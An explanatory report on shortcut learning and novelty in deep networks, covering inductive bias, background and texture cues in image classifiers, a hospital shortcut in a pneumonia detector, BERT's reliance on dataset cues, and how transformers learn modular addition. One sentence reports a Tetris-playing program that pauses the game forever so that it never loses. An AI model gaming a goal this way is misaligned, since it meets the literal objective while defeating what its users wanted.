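# Creative generalisation and shortcut learning in deep neural networks

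## What a shortcut is and what makes an output new

A deep neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour mostly from examples rather than from instructions written by a programmer. Engineers train such networks to label photographs, translate text, play board games and write mathematical proofs. In all of these uses people want generalisation, meaning correct output on cases outside the training examples. A network that answers a new case correctly may have learned a rule that holds widely, or it may rely on a shortcut, which is a cue that accompanies the right answer in the examples and in the test, but not elsewhere.

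The same doubt applies to outputs that look original. A program can play a move that no expert would have played, but the move alone does not show what kind of rule produced it. Working that out requires terms from machine learning to describe kinds of rule and terms from the study of creativity to describe kinds of novelty.

### How training settles on a rule

A network takes in numbers (say, the brightness of each pixel in an image), multiplies and adds them through several layers, and puts out other numbers (say, a score for "star" and a score for "moon"). The multipliers are among its parameters and start at random values. A loss function measures how far the output is from the correct label. An optimisation method, usually some variant of stochastic gradient descent, then calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction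 that lowers it. After many such steps, the network often makes no errors on the training examples.

This procedure only lowers the loss on the examples, and many different rules can lower it equally well. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) studies a case small enough to count these rules. The inputs are strings of seven binary digits, so there are 128 possible inputs, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each. Suppose the network trains on 64 of them. A rule that gets all 64 right can still give either answer on each of the other 64, so 2^64 rules, about 2 × 10^19, fit the training data perfectly. A learner that picked among these rules at random would do no better than chance on the inputs it had not seen.

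Trained networks do much better than a coin when the target rule is simple, so something besides the data must tip the choice. Researchers call it inductive bias: everything in a network's design and training that favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Mingard and colleagues put this in Bayesian terms. Let P(f) be the probability that a network with randomly drawn parameters computes the function f, before any training. Given a training set S,

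P(f | S) = P(S | f) P(f) / P(S),

where P(S | f) is 1 if f fits every example and 0 if it does not. Among the functions that fit, then, the whole difference in probability comes from P(f). For standard networks P(f) falls off roughly exponentially as functions become more complex, with complexity measured by how far a compression method can shorten the function's list of outputs. To check that this bias was responsible for the good performance, the researchers weakened it by drawing the initial parameters from a wider distribution. The altered networks still reached zero training error, but they made significantly more mistakes on unseen inputs when the target was simple. On very complex targets both kinds of network did poorly.

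The strongly biased networks most often ended up with a function simpler than the target. A bias towards simplicity helps a network learn the rule people want unless a simpler rule also fits the data, in which case it hurts. The experiment used artificial functions, so extending the result to photographs is an inference. But *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, lists the same bias among the reasons models learn shortcuts. Another reason it lists is that the relevant features in the available data may be noisier than the irrelevant ones.

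### Four classes of decision rule

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, sort decision rules into four classes, each inside the one before.

The possible rules for a task can be sorted into nested classes. The widest contains every rule, and within it are the rules that get the training examples right. Some of these fail on anything else, as a list of the training images with their labels would, which is called overfitting. A smaller class also passes a same-distribution test, which uses new examples drawn in the same way as the training data, usually by splitting one collection at random. This is often called an i.i.d. test, for "independent and identically distributed". Within that class is the intended solution, the rule that the people who set the task wanted the network to learn. It also works on out-of-distribution tests, whose examples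 differ systematically from the training data. A shortcut is a rule that passes the same-distribution test but is not the intended solution, and it fails when conditions change in ways that would leave the intended rule still working.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a toy example in which a network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons are also smaller. The label can therefore be predicted by three rules, based on the object's shape, the number of white pixels, or the object's location. These rules differ in accuracy when the test images are altered.

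| Rule | Fresh images, same pattern | New positions, same sizes | Random sizes, same positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | passes | fails | passes |
| Number of white pixels | passes | passes | fails |
| Shape | passes | passes | passes |

Geirhos and colleagues trained a standard three-layer network, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. It did very well on new images with the old pattern but dropped to random guessing when location no longer matched the category, so it had been using location. The table also shows that passing one altered test does not rule out other shortcuts. If the network had passed with the new positions, it might still have been counting pixels, and only the images with random sizes would have revealed this.

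A network with a different design would have learned a different rule from the same images. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in an image, cannot take the location shortcut in this example. Geirhos and colleagues list four sources of inductive bias: the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimisation method. The most common loss function for classification, for instance, encourages training to stop once the network has found a simple predictor, whatever other information the image holds.

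A network that has learned a shortcut can still generalise. Standard image networks label certain abstract patterns "guitar" with high certainty, although the patterns look like nothing in their training data. The networks are applying a learned rule to new images, but in a way that nobody intended.

### People fix the intended solution

All three rules fit the images of stars and moons, and nothing in the images makes shape the right one. Geirhos and colleagues grant that the choice among them is up to the viewer, even if people tend to agree on it.

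The survey *Navigating Shortcuts* formally defines shortcuts relative to a task. Someone first designates certain input features as relevant to the task. A correlation between any other feature and the target is then spurious, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. The survey's running example is a set of bird photographs in which waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land. If the task is to classify birds by their bodies, the correlation with the background is spurious. If the task is to sort the same photographs by habitat, the background becomes the relevant feature and the correlation with the bird's body becomes spurious. Similarly, a classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them takes a shortcut if the task is to identify the animal, but not if the task is to identify the habitat.

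Researchers disagree about what makes a correlation spurious. In statistics the word means "not causal", but when Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 machine-learning papers in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, they found only 12 that reasoned in causal terms. Far more objected that the correlation would not generalise (44%), was irrelevant to the task (36%), was harmful (28%) or was one a human would not have used (18%), and many gave more than one reason. Bell and Wang also point out that every correlation fails in some possible distribution, so no rule can generalise to all of them. Anyone who objects that a correlation will not generalise therefore needs to specify the distributions in which it should hold.

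What counts as a shortcut is partly a matter of taste, because people choose the task and which changes matter. Once they have chosen, an experiment can show whether a network's accuracy collapses when the stars move. But if nobody stated the intended rule in advance, two researchers can accept every measurement and still disagree about whether the network took a shortcut, because they disagree about what the task was.

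### New, surprising and valuable

Discussions of what makes an output creative most often start from the work of the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the introduction to her 2004 book *The Creative Mind*, defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable. There are many other definitions. *Creativity in AI* (2024), a survey, cites a list of more than 100, and some theorists would drop the requirement of value. *Insightful artificial intelligence* (Halina, 2021) uses Boden's three criteria to define a creative product and treats the process behind the product separately. This lets one ask whether an output is new and valuable before asking whether creativity also needs a certain process or an agent.

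"New" has two meanings. Boden imagines a girl of twelve who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had already made the comparison, but it is new to her. Boden calls this psychological creativity, or P-creativity. An idea is historically creative, or H-creative, if nobody has had it before, as far as anyone knows. Every H-creative idea is also P-creative, and Boden thinks that P-creativity is what psychologists need to explain, including how the girl arrived at a thought she had never had.

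Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, distinguishes three kinds of surprise, each tied to a way of being creative. An idea may be surprising because it combines familiar ideas in an improbable way, such as describing sleep as a knitter. It may also be surprising because no one had realised that an existing style of thinking allowed it. This is exploratory creativity, and most professional artists and scientists spend most of their time on it. The deepest surprise comes from an idea that seemed impossible until someone changed the rules of the style. The chemist Friedrich von Kekulé, for example, could propose that benzene is a ring only by changing the rule that organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms. Boden concedes that the line between exploring a style and transforming it is not sharp. Any rule change, however trivial, allows something that was impossible before, so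 someone has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental.

Boden does not try to count the meanings of "valuable". Values differ between cultures and change over time, and she concludes that many arguments about creativity are really arguments about value. People therefore decide what counts as valuable, much as they decide which solution to a task is the intended one. Value is easier to judge in mathematics because a proof is either correct or incorrect, but correctness does not settle whether the theorem was worth proving.

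### "New to the maker" for a trained model

The girl's originality depends on what she has read. For a system trained on a large body of text, the closest counterpart to her reading is the training data. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2023), in *On the Creativity of Large Language Models*, interpret Boden this way and count a text as new to the model if it is not in the training set. They add a third kind of novelty, new to the beholder, which explains why readers often find a model's output creative even when it is new neither to the model nor in human history.

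Other researchers measure P-creativity against different baselines. In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) require only a record of the model's earlier behaviour, and score a response by its distance from a set of reference responses to the same prompt. *CreativeBench* (2026) looks for correct solutions that differ from what the model would most likely have produced, or from the source components of the problem. In *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) compare each solution with the agent's own earlier solutions in the same run.

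An output can be new under one of these readings and not under another. Suppose a language model recites, for the first time, a paragraph that it stored during training. The paragraph is new compared with the model's earlier outputs, but it is a copy of its training data. Only a comparison with the training data can show whether a model has gone beyond its examples. Even that comparison leaves some cases unclear. Boden anticipates this in her story about the girl, whose remark she would hesitate over if an adult had just introduced one or more of its key ideas into the conversation.

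Albalak and colleagues argue that the gap between what is new to the model and what is new to humanity is closing, because models are trained on ever more of what people have written. That is plausible for the largest language models, but it does not hold for a network trained on a few thousand pictures. *CreativeBench* also points out that training stops at some date, so the model's data always miss the latest human work. It is therefore safest to name the reference corpus, which is the body of text, images or literature used to check whether the output is new.

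Novelty relative to a corpus also doesn't guarantee value. Bhushan and colleagues had language-model agents work on ten machine-learning competitions and compared the agents' solutions with 877 to 3,747 public human solutions per competition. The agents' approaches scored as more novel than those of human medal winners but performed worse.

### Two independent distinctions

This report uses "creative generalisation", which is not an established term, to mean output that is new relative to the training data, is correct or valuable, and comes from a rule that also works on other new cases. The definition covers both whether the output is new and whether the rule is broad or narrow, and neither determines the other.

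| | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| New output | A joke program composes riddles that nobody stored in it, with rules that work across a large vocabulary | A program told to play Tetris pauses the game for ever, and so never loses |
| Output already in the data | A network that goes by shape labels a star from its own training set | A lookup table returns the stored label of a training image |

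The behaviour of the Tetris program that Geirhos and colleagues cite is both original and a shortcut. Nobody had shown the program this trick, and it meets the goal as literally stated, but it is useless if someone wants to see Tetris played. Conversely, a dull, familiar answer can come from exactly the rule that people hoped for.

Whether an output counts as new can depend on the reference corpus. Boden mentions programs that drew scientific generalisations people had discovered centuries earlier. These results were new relative to the programs' own data but not to the history of science.

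It is easy to tell how broad the rules of the joke program JAPE are, because its programmer wrote them down. Boden describes them as schemas for nine types of punning riddle, applied to a network of more than 30,000 word units. No one can read the rule off a trained network like this, so its breadth has to be tested. The Go program AlphaGo played repeatedly along the second line of the board, which an old Go proverb advises against, and Halina counts its play as novel, surprising and valuable. That is good evidence that AlphaGo belongs in the upper row of the table, but its column depends on how well its rule works in positions unlike those that strong players usually reach.

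## Image classifiers that relied on background and texture

The best-known example of a shortcut is a failure to recognise a cow away from grass. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) includes it only as an illustration, using three photographs of cows labelled by a commercial image-tagging service. For cows in a pasture, the service returned "cow", "pasture" and "grass", each with a confidence of 0.99. For a beach scene, its five most confident labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. For another unusual scene, its most specific animal label was "mammal". Three photographs cannot show how often this happens, or that the service relied on grass.

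### Animals at unfamiliar locations

The measurements in the same paper come from camera traps, which are cameras left in the wild that take a picture when something warm or moving passes. Because the cameras don't move, the background hardly changes between pictures. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest and trained a network to sort them into 15 kinds of animal, plus a category for empty frames. They trained it on images taken at ten locations on even-numbered days, then tested it on images from the same ten locations on odd-numbered days and on images from nine locations not used in training.

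The network misclassified 20.83% of the images from familiar locations and 41.08% of those from new ones. The overall mix of species was similar, so unfamiliar animals probably do not explain the difference. When the researchers cropped each picture to a box around the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%. Cropping removes most of the scenery, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations, so the scenery is unlikely to be the whole explanation. New locations also have different lighting and often a different camera, and the experiment did not vary these separately.

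### A pneumonia detector at three hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested one particular cue, the hospital an X-ray came from. They trained networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, and kept X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana for an outside test. In the records, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Anything in an X-ray that identified the hospital was therefore a strong clue to the diagnosis.

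The researchers scored the networks by AUC, which is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a random image with pneumonia than to a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. A network trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. It also did worse when tested on each of the two hospitals separately, with 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Recognising the hospital helps only when the test mixes images from both, because a network can then raise its AUC a lot just by scoring Mount Sinai patients higher. A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate got 0.861 on the mixed test.

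Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from. It was separate from their pneumonia detector, though people often retell the study as if the detector had identified the hospital. The separate network was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. A metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture helped, but most regions of an image were enough without it. This shows that the images contained information about the hospital, but it doesn't show that the pneumonia detector used that information.

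Better evidence for that comes from an experiment that varied how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia. The researchers drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on familiar hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, it scored 0.899 on familiar hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise, but the large gain at the familiar hospitals clearly did not carry over.

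### Setting shape against texture

In most photographs, an animal's shape and the texture of its coat indicate the same label, so a correct answer does not show which one a network used. Silhouettes and line drawings remove the texture, but networks often fail on pictures unlike their training photographs. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, therefore built images in which shape and texture indicated different labels. They tested convolutional networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

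The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, covering 16 categories. They kept only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. They then combined the photographs with the textures by style transfer, which adjusts an image until its layout matches one picture and its surface statistics match another. For example, a photograph of a cat and a close-up of elephant skin give a cat-shaped image with the skin of an elephant. The full set contained 1,280 such images.

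People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 category icons. The networks classified the same images. The researchers counted the answers that matched the image's shape (S) and those that matched its texture (T), discarded the rest, and calculated the shape share, S / (S + T).

| | Shape share |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
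| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The four networks date from 2012 to 2015. Their design did not force them to use texture. The researchers gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a random painting and trained a ResNet-50 on the results. Its shape share was 81%, compared with 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this interpretation. Style transfer puts elephant skin over the background as well as the cat, so the image contains much more texture than shape. The "texture" also includes colour and pieces of outline. People answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape. An experiment in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) supports the objection about the background.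 A ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly as texture was gradually restored to a background that had been masked to white.

Burgert and colleagues removed cues from ordinary photographs instead of combining conflicting cues in one picture. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up smaller parts. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that largely preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals, so a low number means that the cue mattered a lot.

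| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

A vision transformer is a newer design in which each patch of the image can use information from all the others, and CLIP is a model trained on images paired with text. With basic training, the ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when the filter reduced texture and almost three-quarters when shuffling broke up local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent bias towards texture and rely mostly on local shape.

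The 6 × 6 shuffle was more thorough than the smoothing, however. By the researchers' own measures, it left about 18% of the shape, while smoothing left about 52% of the texture. This difference may explain part of the gap between 79.5 and 27.6, as may the artificial edges that shuffling adds. Still, people kept 76.3% of their accuracy on the same shuffled pictures, so the pictures remained recognisable.

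### Why the two methods disagree

A network can show a strong preference for texture in a cue-conflict test, which measures which cue wins, but little reliance on it in a suppression test, which measures which cue the network cannot do without. Suppose a network can recognise a cat by its fur alone or by its outline alone, but gives the fur more weight. If someone smooths away the fur, the network still classifies the image as a cat because it can use the outline. If someone puts elephant skin on the cat's outline, the network classifies the image as an elephant because it gives texture more weight.

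The researchers also define texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues count many bottles side by side as a texture, because the pattern is much the same all over the image. Under Burgert and colleagues' definitions, the contours of each bottle are local shape. A network that relies on small contours could therefore count as biased towards texture in the 2018 study and reliant on shape in the 2025 one. Both sets of results fit a network that depends heavily on small-scale detail.

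Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise the score itself in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. Because the score is a ratio, a network that recognises the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that recognises them in 80% and 20%. When they let convolutional networks choose among all the ImageNet categories, the networks named the shape in only 4% of the old images on average and the texture in 21%. Most answers matched neither cue, and the original score excludes such answers.

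Kim and colleagues built a new test from pictures that each show one clear cue. On this test a ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, nearly an even split, compared with 0.77 on the old images. The new number depends on the choice of categories too, since the researchers picked ten that are easy to recognise by shape and ten by texture. But it is no longer safe to cite the 2018 shares as a general fact about neural networks, because they describe how four early networks classified one kind of artificial image.

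### An argument test that needed no argument

Language models have also learned shortcuts. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) tested whether BERT, an early transformer language model, could follow an argument. BERT's best score was 77%, three points below the average for people without training.

The score surprised Niven and Kao, who looked for statistical cues in the dataset that pointed to the correct answer and showed that a range of models exploited them. They then built an adversarial version of the dataset in which the cue words appeared equally often with right and wrong answers, so the cues no longer helped. On this version, the performance of all the models fell to chance.

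BERT lost all of its earlier success, unlike the pneumonia detector in the hospital study. The detector still scored 0.815 in Indiana, well above 0.5, so it had learned something about X-rays that carried over. Niven and Kao conclude that the cues accounted for all of BERT's success. Their result applies to the models they tested, which are small and old by today's standards.

Researchers can also expose a shortcut in a text task by hiding part of the input. In natural language inference, a model decides how one sentence (the hypothesis) relates to another (the premise), for instance whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. *Robust Task-Oriented Dialogue Generation with Contrastive Pre-training and Adversarial Filtering* (2022) cites earlier researchers who found that simple classifiers could do as well from the hypothesis alone as a model that saw both sentences. Because these classifiers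 never saw the premise, they could not have been working out what followed from it.

### Where shortcuts come from

A shortcut requires a cue in the data that predicts the label and a training method that lets the model rely on it. *Navigating Shortcuts* separates cues that exist in the world from cues that people introduce when they collect data. Cows tend to stand on grass, for example, but a photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of waterbirds is linked to them only in that dataset. The hospital cue also came largely from data collection, because Zech and colleagues combined a set of X-rays that had many cases of pneumonia with one that had few.

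An image classifier can learn to rely on background or texture because, as with the stars and moons, any rule that gets the training labels right is good enough. "Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" (Geirhos et al., 2020) points out that a classifier does not have to learn how one feature of a cow fits with all the others.

A network can classify many ImageNet photographs using only very small features. The 2018 texture study included BagNets, which are networks that process only small square patches and cannot use the way distant patches fit together. With patches 9 pixels wide, a BagNet had the correct label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. This fell to 10.0% for a BagNet trained and tested on the images in the style of paintings, where local texture is a poor guide to the category. Training on ImageNet therefore rewarded networks for relying on small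 details.

A few counterexamples in the training data may not be enough to stop a network from relying on a shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts* notes that a network with very many parameters can memorise the examples that don't fit the shortcut instead of learning the relevant features. For example, it could keep using grass to recognise cows and memorise the few images of cows on beaches.

### Whether more data removes them

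Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that even very large and varied datasets contain systematic biases, so showing a network cows in many more places would not be enough to stop grass from being a useful cue. The hospital study gives some support both to this argument and to the view that more varied data helps. A network trained only on NIH images scored 0.725 in Indiana, one trained only on Mount Sinai images scored 0.756, and one trained on both scored 0.815, though the margins of error are wide. Adding a second hospital seems to have helped, but it also created the shortcut that inflated the score at the two hospitals used for training.

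More recent results on large vision models are encouraging. Of the models Burgert and colleagues tested, CLIP came closest to people. On a new test by Kim and colleagues, a statistically significant shape bias appeared in all the OpenCLIP models, trained on about two billion images paired with text, and all the DINOv2 models, trained on about 142 million unlabelled images.

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested shape recognition more strictly in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They generated sets of 16 square patches that form one object, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different object, such as an elephant, in another. A model scores a point only if it recognises both objects, so it has to use the arrangement of the patches. The best of the 86 models tested came close to human scores. Models trained on images with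 altered styles classify by shape rather than texture much more often than ordinary models in cue-conflict tests, but they did little or no better on this test.

Doshi and colleagues also compared two vision transformers of the same size. One had learned from category labels and recognised both objects in 23.61% of the pairs. The other, SigLIP, had learned from images with text and recognised both in 77.78%. Their accuracies on ImageNet, the usual benchmark, were 76.35% and 74.96%, which did not reflect this difference.

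These comparisons do not show that the amount of data made the difference, because SigLIP and CLIP also had a different training task, matching images with text. In Burgert and colleagues' tests, a modern training recipe also raised a ResNet-50 from 27.6% to 61.8% under the 6 × 6 shuffle. The researchers think the recipe helped through stronger regularisation, more varied alterations of the training images and longer training. Isolating the effect of scale would require varying the amount of data while keeping the rest of the training the same.

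A model that recognises shapes well may still use other shortcuts. Doshi and colleagues found that models with high anagram scores tended to do better on a test of whether they follow the object or the background, which is a good sign. But researchers are still working on recognition in unfamiliar places, and *WildIng* (2026) studies it using Beery and colleagues' camera-trap images and photographs from the Serengeti. Results about shape and texture are not evidence for or against shortcut use in language models, and BERT's failure in 2019 is no substitute for testing current models. Altered puzzles and word problems, discussed later, are a more direct test.

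### Cues that nobody thought to test

Researchers designed each of these tests around a cue or change of conditions they already suspected, so the tests can miss other cues. For example, Zech and colleagues discovered only by looking through images by hand that Mount Sinai stored X-rays from its emergency department with the colours inverted. A network could tell emergency patients from patients on the wards with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). A detector developed for Mount Sinai alone could therefore have used the department as a shortcut.

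Testing at other hospitals would not catch every problem. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, which is visible on an X-ray. Zech and colleagues warn that a network might learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. Such a network could do well at any hospital where doctors use chest tubes and still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

With some methods, researchers can search for shortcuts without first guessing what they might be. In *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023) trained a network to compress each image into a few numbers and reconstruct the image from them. They picked the numbers that best predicted the label, then changed one at a time and looked at how the reconstruction changed. In a dataset about the quality of lemons, one of these numbers controlled the zoom, which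 predicted the label because close-ups tended to show bad lemons. As far as the researchers know, nobody had noticed this before.

Müller and colleagues also tried heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's answer. On a dataset of faces with a known gender shortcut, the heatmaps highlighted hair, foreheads and eyes, and none of them made the shortcut obvious. A person could find it with the compression method, but had to look at the changing faces, recognise that gender was changing, and judge it irrelevant to the task.

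## Whether transformers learn arithmetic as one procedure or as many special rules

In all the tests on image classifiers and BERT, researchers changed the input and measured the effect on accuracy. With arithmetic, they can also compare the network's internal calculation with known ways of adding. Everyone agrees on the right answer to a sum, and if the numbers are small enough, researchers can test the network on every possible sum.

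A transformer turns each piece of its input, called a token, into a list of numbers. Attention layers move information between tokens, and layers of units called neurons process the information at each token. Finally, the transformer scores every possible next token, and the one with the highest score is the most likely output.

### A network that learned its table late

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of simple operations. One was addition modulo 97, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 97. Clocks work the same way with 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock. The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, without digits or order, so they could learn about the numbers only from the equations. The researchers trained them on a random subset of the equations and tested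 them on the rest.

In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a network on half the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all the training equations right in fewer than 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of generalising until about step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to do as well on the test equations. The researchers called this delayed generalisation "grokking". It typically occurred when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise at all. With more data, training and test accuracy tended to rise together. On one operation, x³ + xy² + y, the network only memorised, even when trained on 95% of the table.

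The long delay before a network generalises depends on the training conditions, although the sudden improvement that follows can look like a moment of insight. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) deliberately produced the delay in image, language and molecule tasks, and removed it from arithmetic tasks.

The random split makes this a same-distribution test. But the training and test equations together make up the whole table, so there are no others on which to test a network that gets them all right. Researchers have to examine the network's internal computations to find out what method it uses.

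### Addition by rotation

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113. The model trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

The network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by adding their angles. For example, 3 + 5 modulo 7 is 1. Seven numbers spaced evenly around a circle are 51.4° apart, so 3 is at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°. These angles add up to 411.4°, which is one full turn plus 51.4°, the position of 1. The network needs no extra step to find the remainder because a full turn leads back to the start.

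The network doesn't store angles as such. It stores the cosine and sine of each angle, and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry, where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For 3 + 5, the first gives (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) = 0.62 and the second gives 0.78, which are the cosine and sine of 51.4°. The last layer then scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)). This score is 1 when c is the right answer and smaller for every other c.

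The network repeats the calculation with the numbers spaced at different multiples of the basic angle and adds up the scores. The table shows this for 3 + 5 with two spacings.

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing 51.4° | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Spacing 102.9° | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
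| Total | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

Each row is a wave, and the waves peak together only at the right answer. The right answer leads by 0.38 with one spacing and by 1.60 with two. Combining spacings matters more with 113 numbers, because with any single spacing the second-best candidate scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The trained network used five spacings, which Nanda and colleagues call its key frequencies.

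### Removing parts of the calculation

To test whether the wave patterns inside a network affect its answers or are only a by-product, Nanda and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the calculation and measured the loss again. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the output scores raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the components that belong to the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, so the other components had been making the network's predictions slightly worse. Replacing the output of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas did not change accuracy.

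To follow how the mechanism developed, they also removed the key frequencies at each stage of training and measured how well the network did on its training examples. For the first 1,400 passes this made little difference, because the network was memorising. The damage then grew steadily until about pass 9,400, which showed that the network was already relying on the trigonometric method for examples it had memorised, although its test results had not yet improved. Test performance improved suddenly between passes 9,400 and 14,000, while the network lost the remaining memorised answers.

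Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a training setting that keeps shrinking the parameters. The trigonometric method needs smaller parameters than a memorised table, so weight decay favours it. Their networks generalised late only with weight decay or some similar pressure. But the best-known run by Power and colleagues had no weight decay, so weight decay can't be the only possible cause.

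The measurements also have a practical limit, because the researchers could only tell which frequencies to look for by examining the finished network. They say they could not have predicted when the jump would come.

### A second way to fill the same table

Transformers do not always learn this method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call it the Clock and found that a similar network learned a different one, the Pizza. That network also placed the numbers on a circle, but it used the midpoint between the two inputs. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 and the midpoint of 12 and 4 both lie on the line from the centre to 2. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and each sum has its own line.

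With a single circle, the Pizza method cannot distinguish between the sums of pairs that are opposite each other on the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The network compensated by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair that was opposite on one was not opposite on another. With only one circle left in place, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

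The Clock needs to multiply two inputs, and the network that learned the Pizza had fixed attention, which removes an easy way to do this. This small design change led to a different method for the same table. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both methods are versions of a more abstract procedure related to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how a number can be identified from its remainders when divided by several divisors. So whether two networks use the same procedure can depend on how detailed the description is. Even a network described as using one procedure may get its accuracy from several imperfect copies of it.

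### Partial rules in language models

A language model learns arithmetic as a small part of learning to predict text, and nothing forces it to find a compact method. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four language models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. They used short prompts such as "226 − 68 =", in which each number was a single token, and measured how much each neuron contributed to the right answer.

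Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for most of the performance on arithmetic. Many of these neurons responded to a pattern a person can recognise. One neuron in Llama3-8B was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when an operand was even, or when the result left a certain remainder after division by a particular number. For 226 − 68, many neurons each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they put it ahead of the other numbers, though none identifies the answer alone. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" and sorted 91% of the important neurons in Llama3-8B into one or more types of partial rule.

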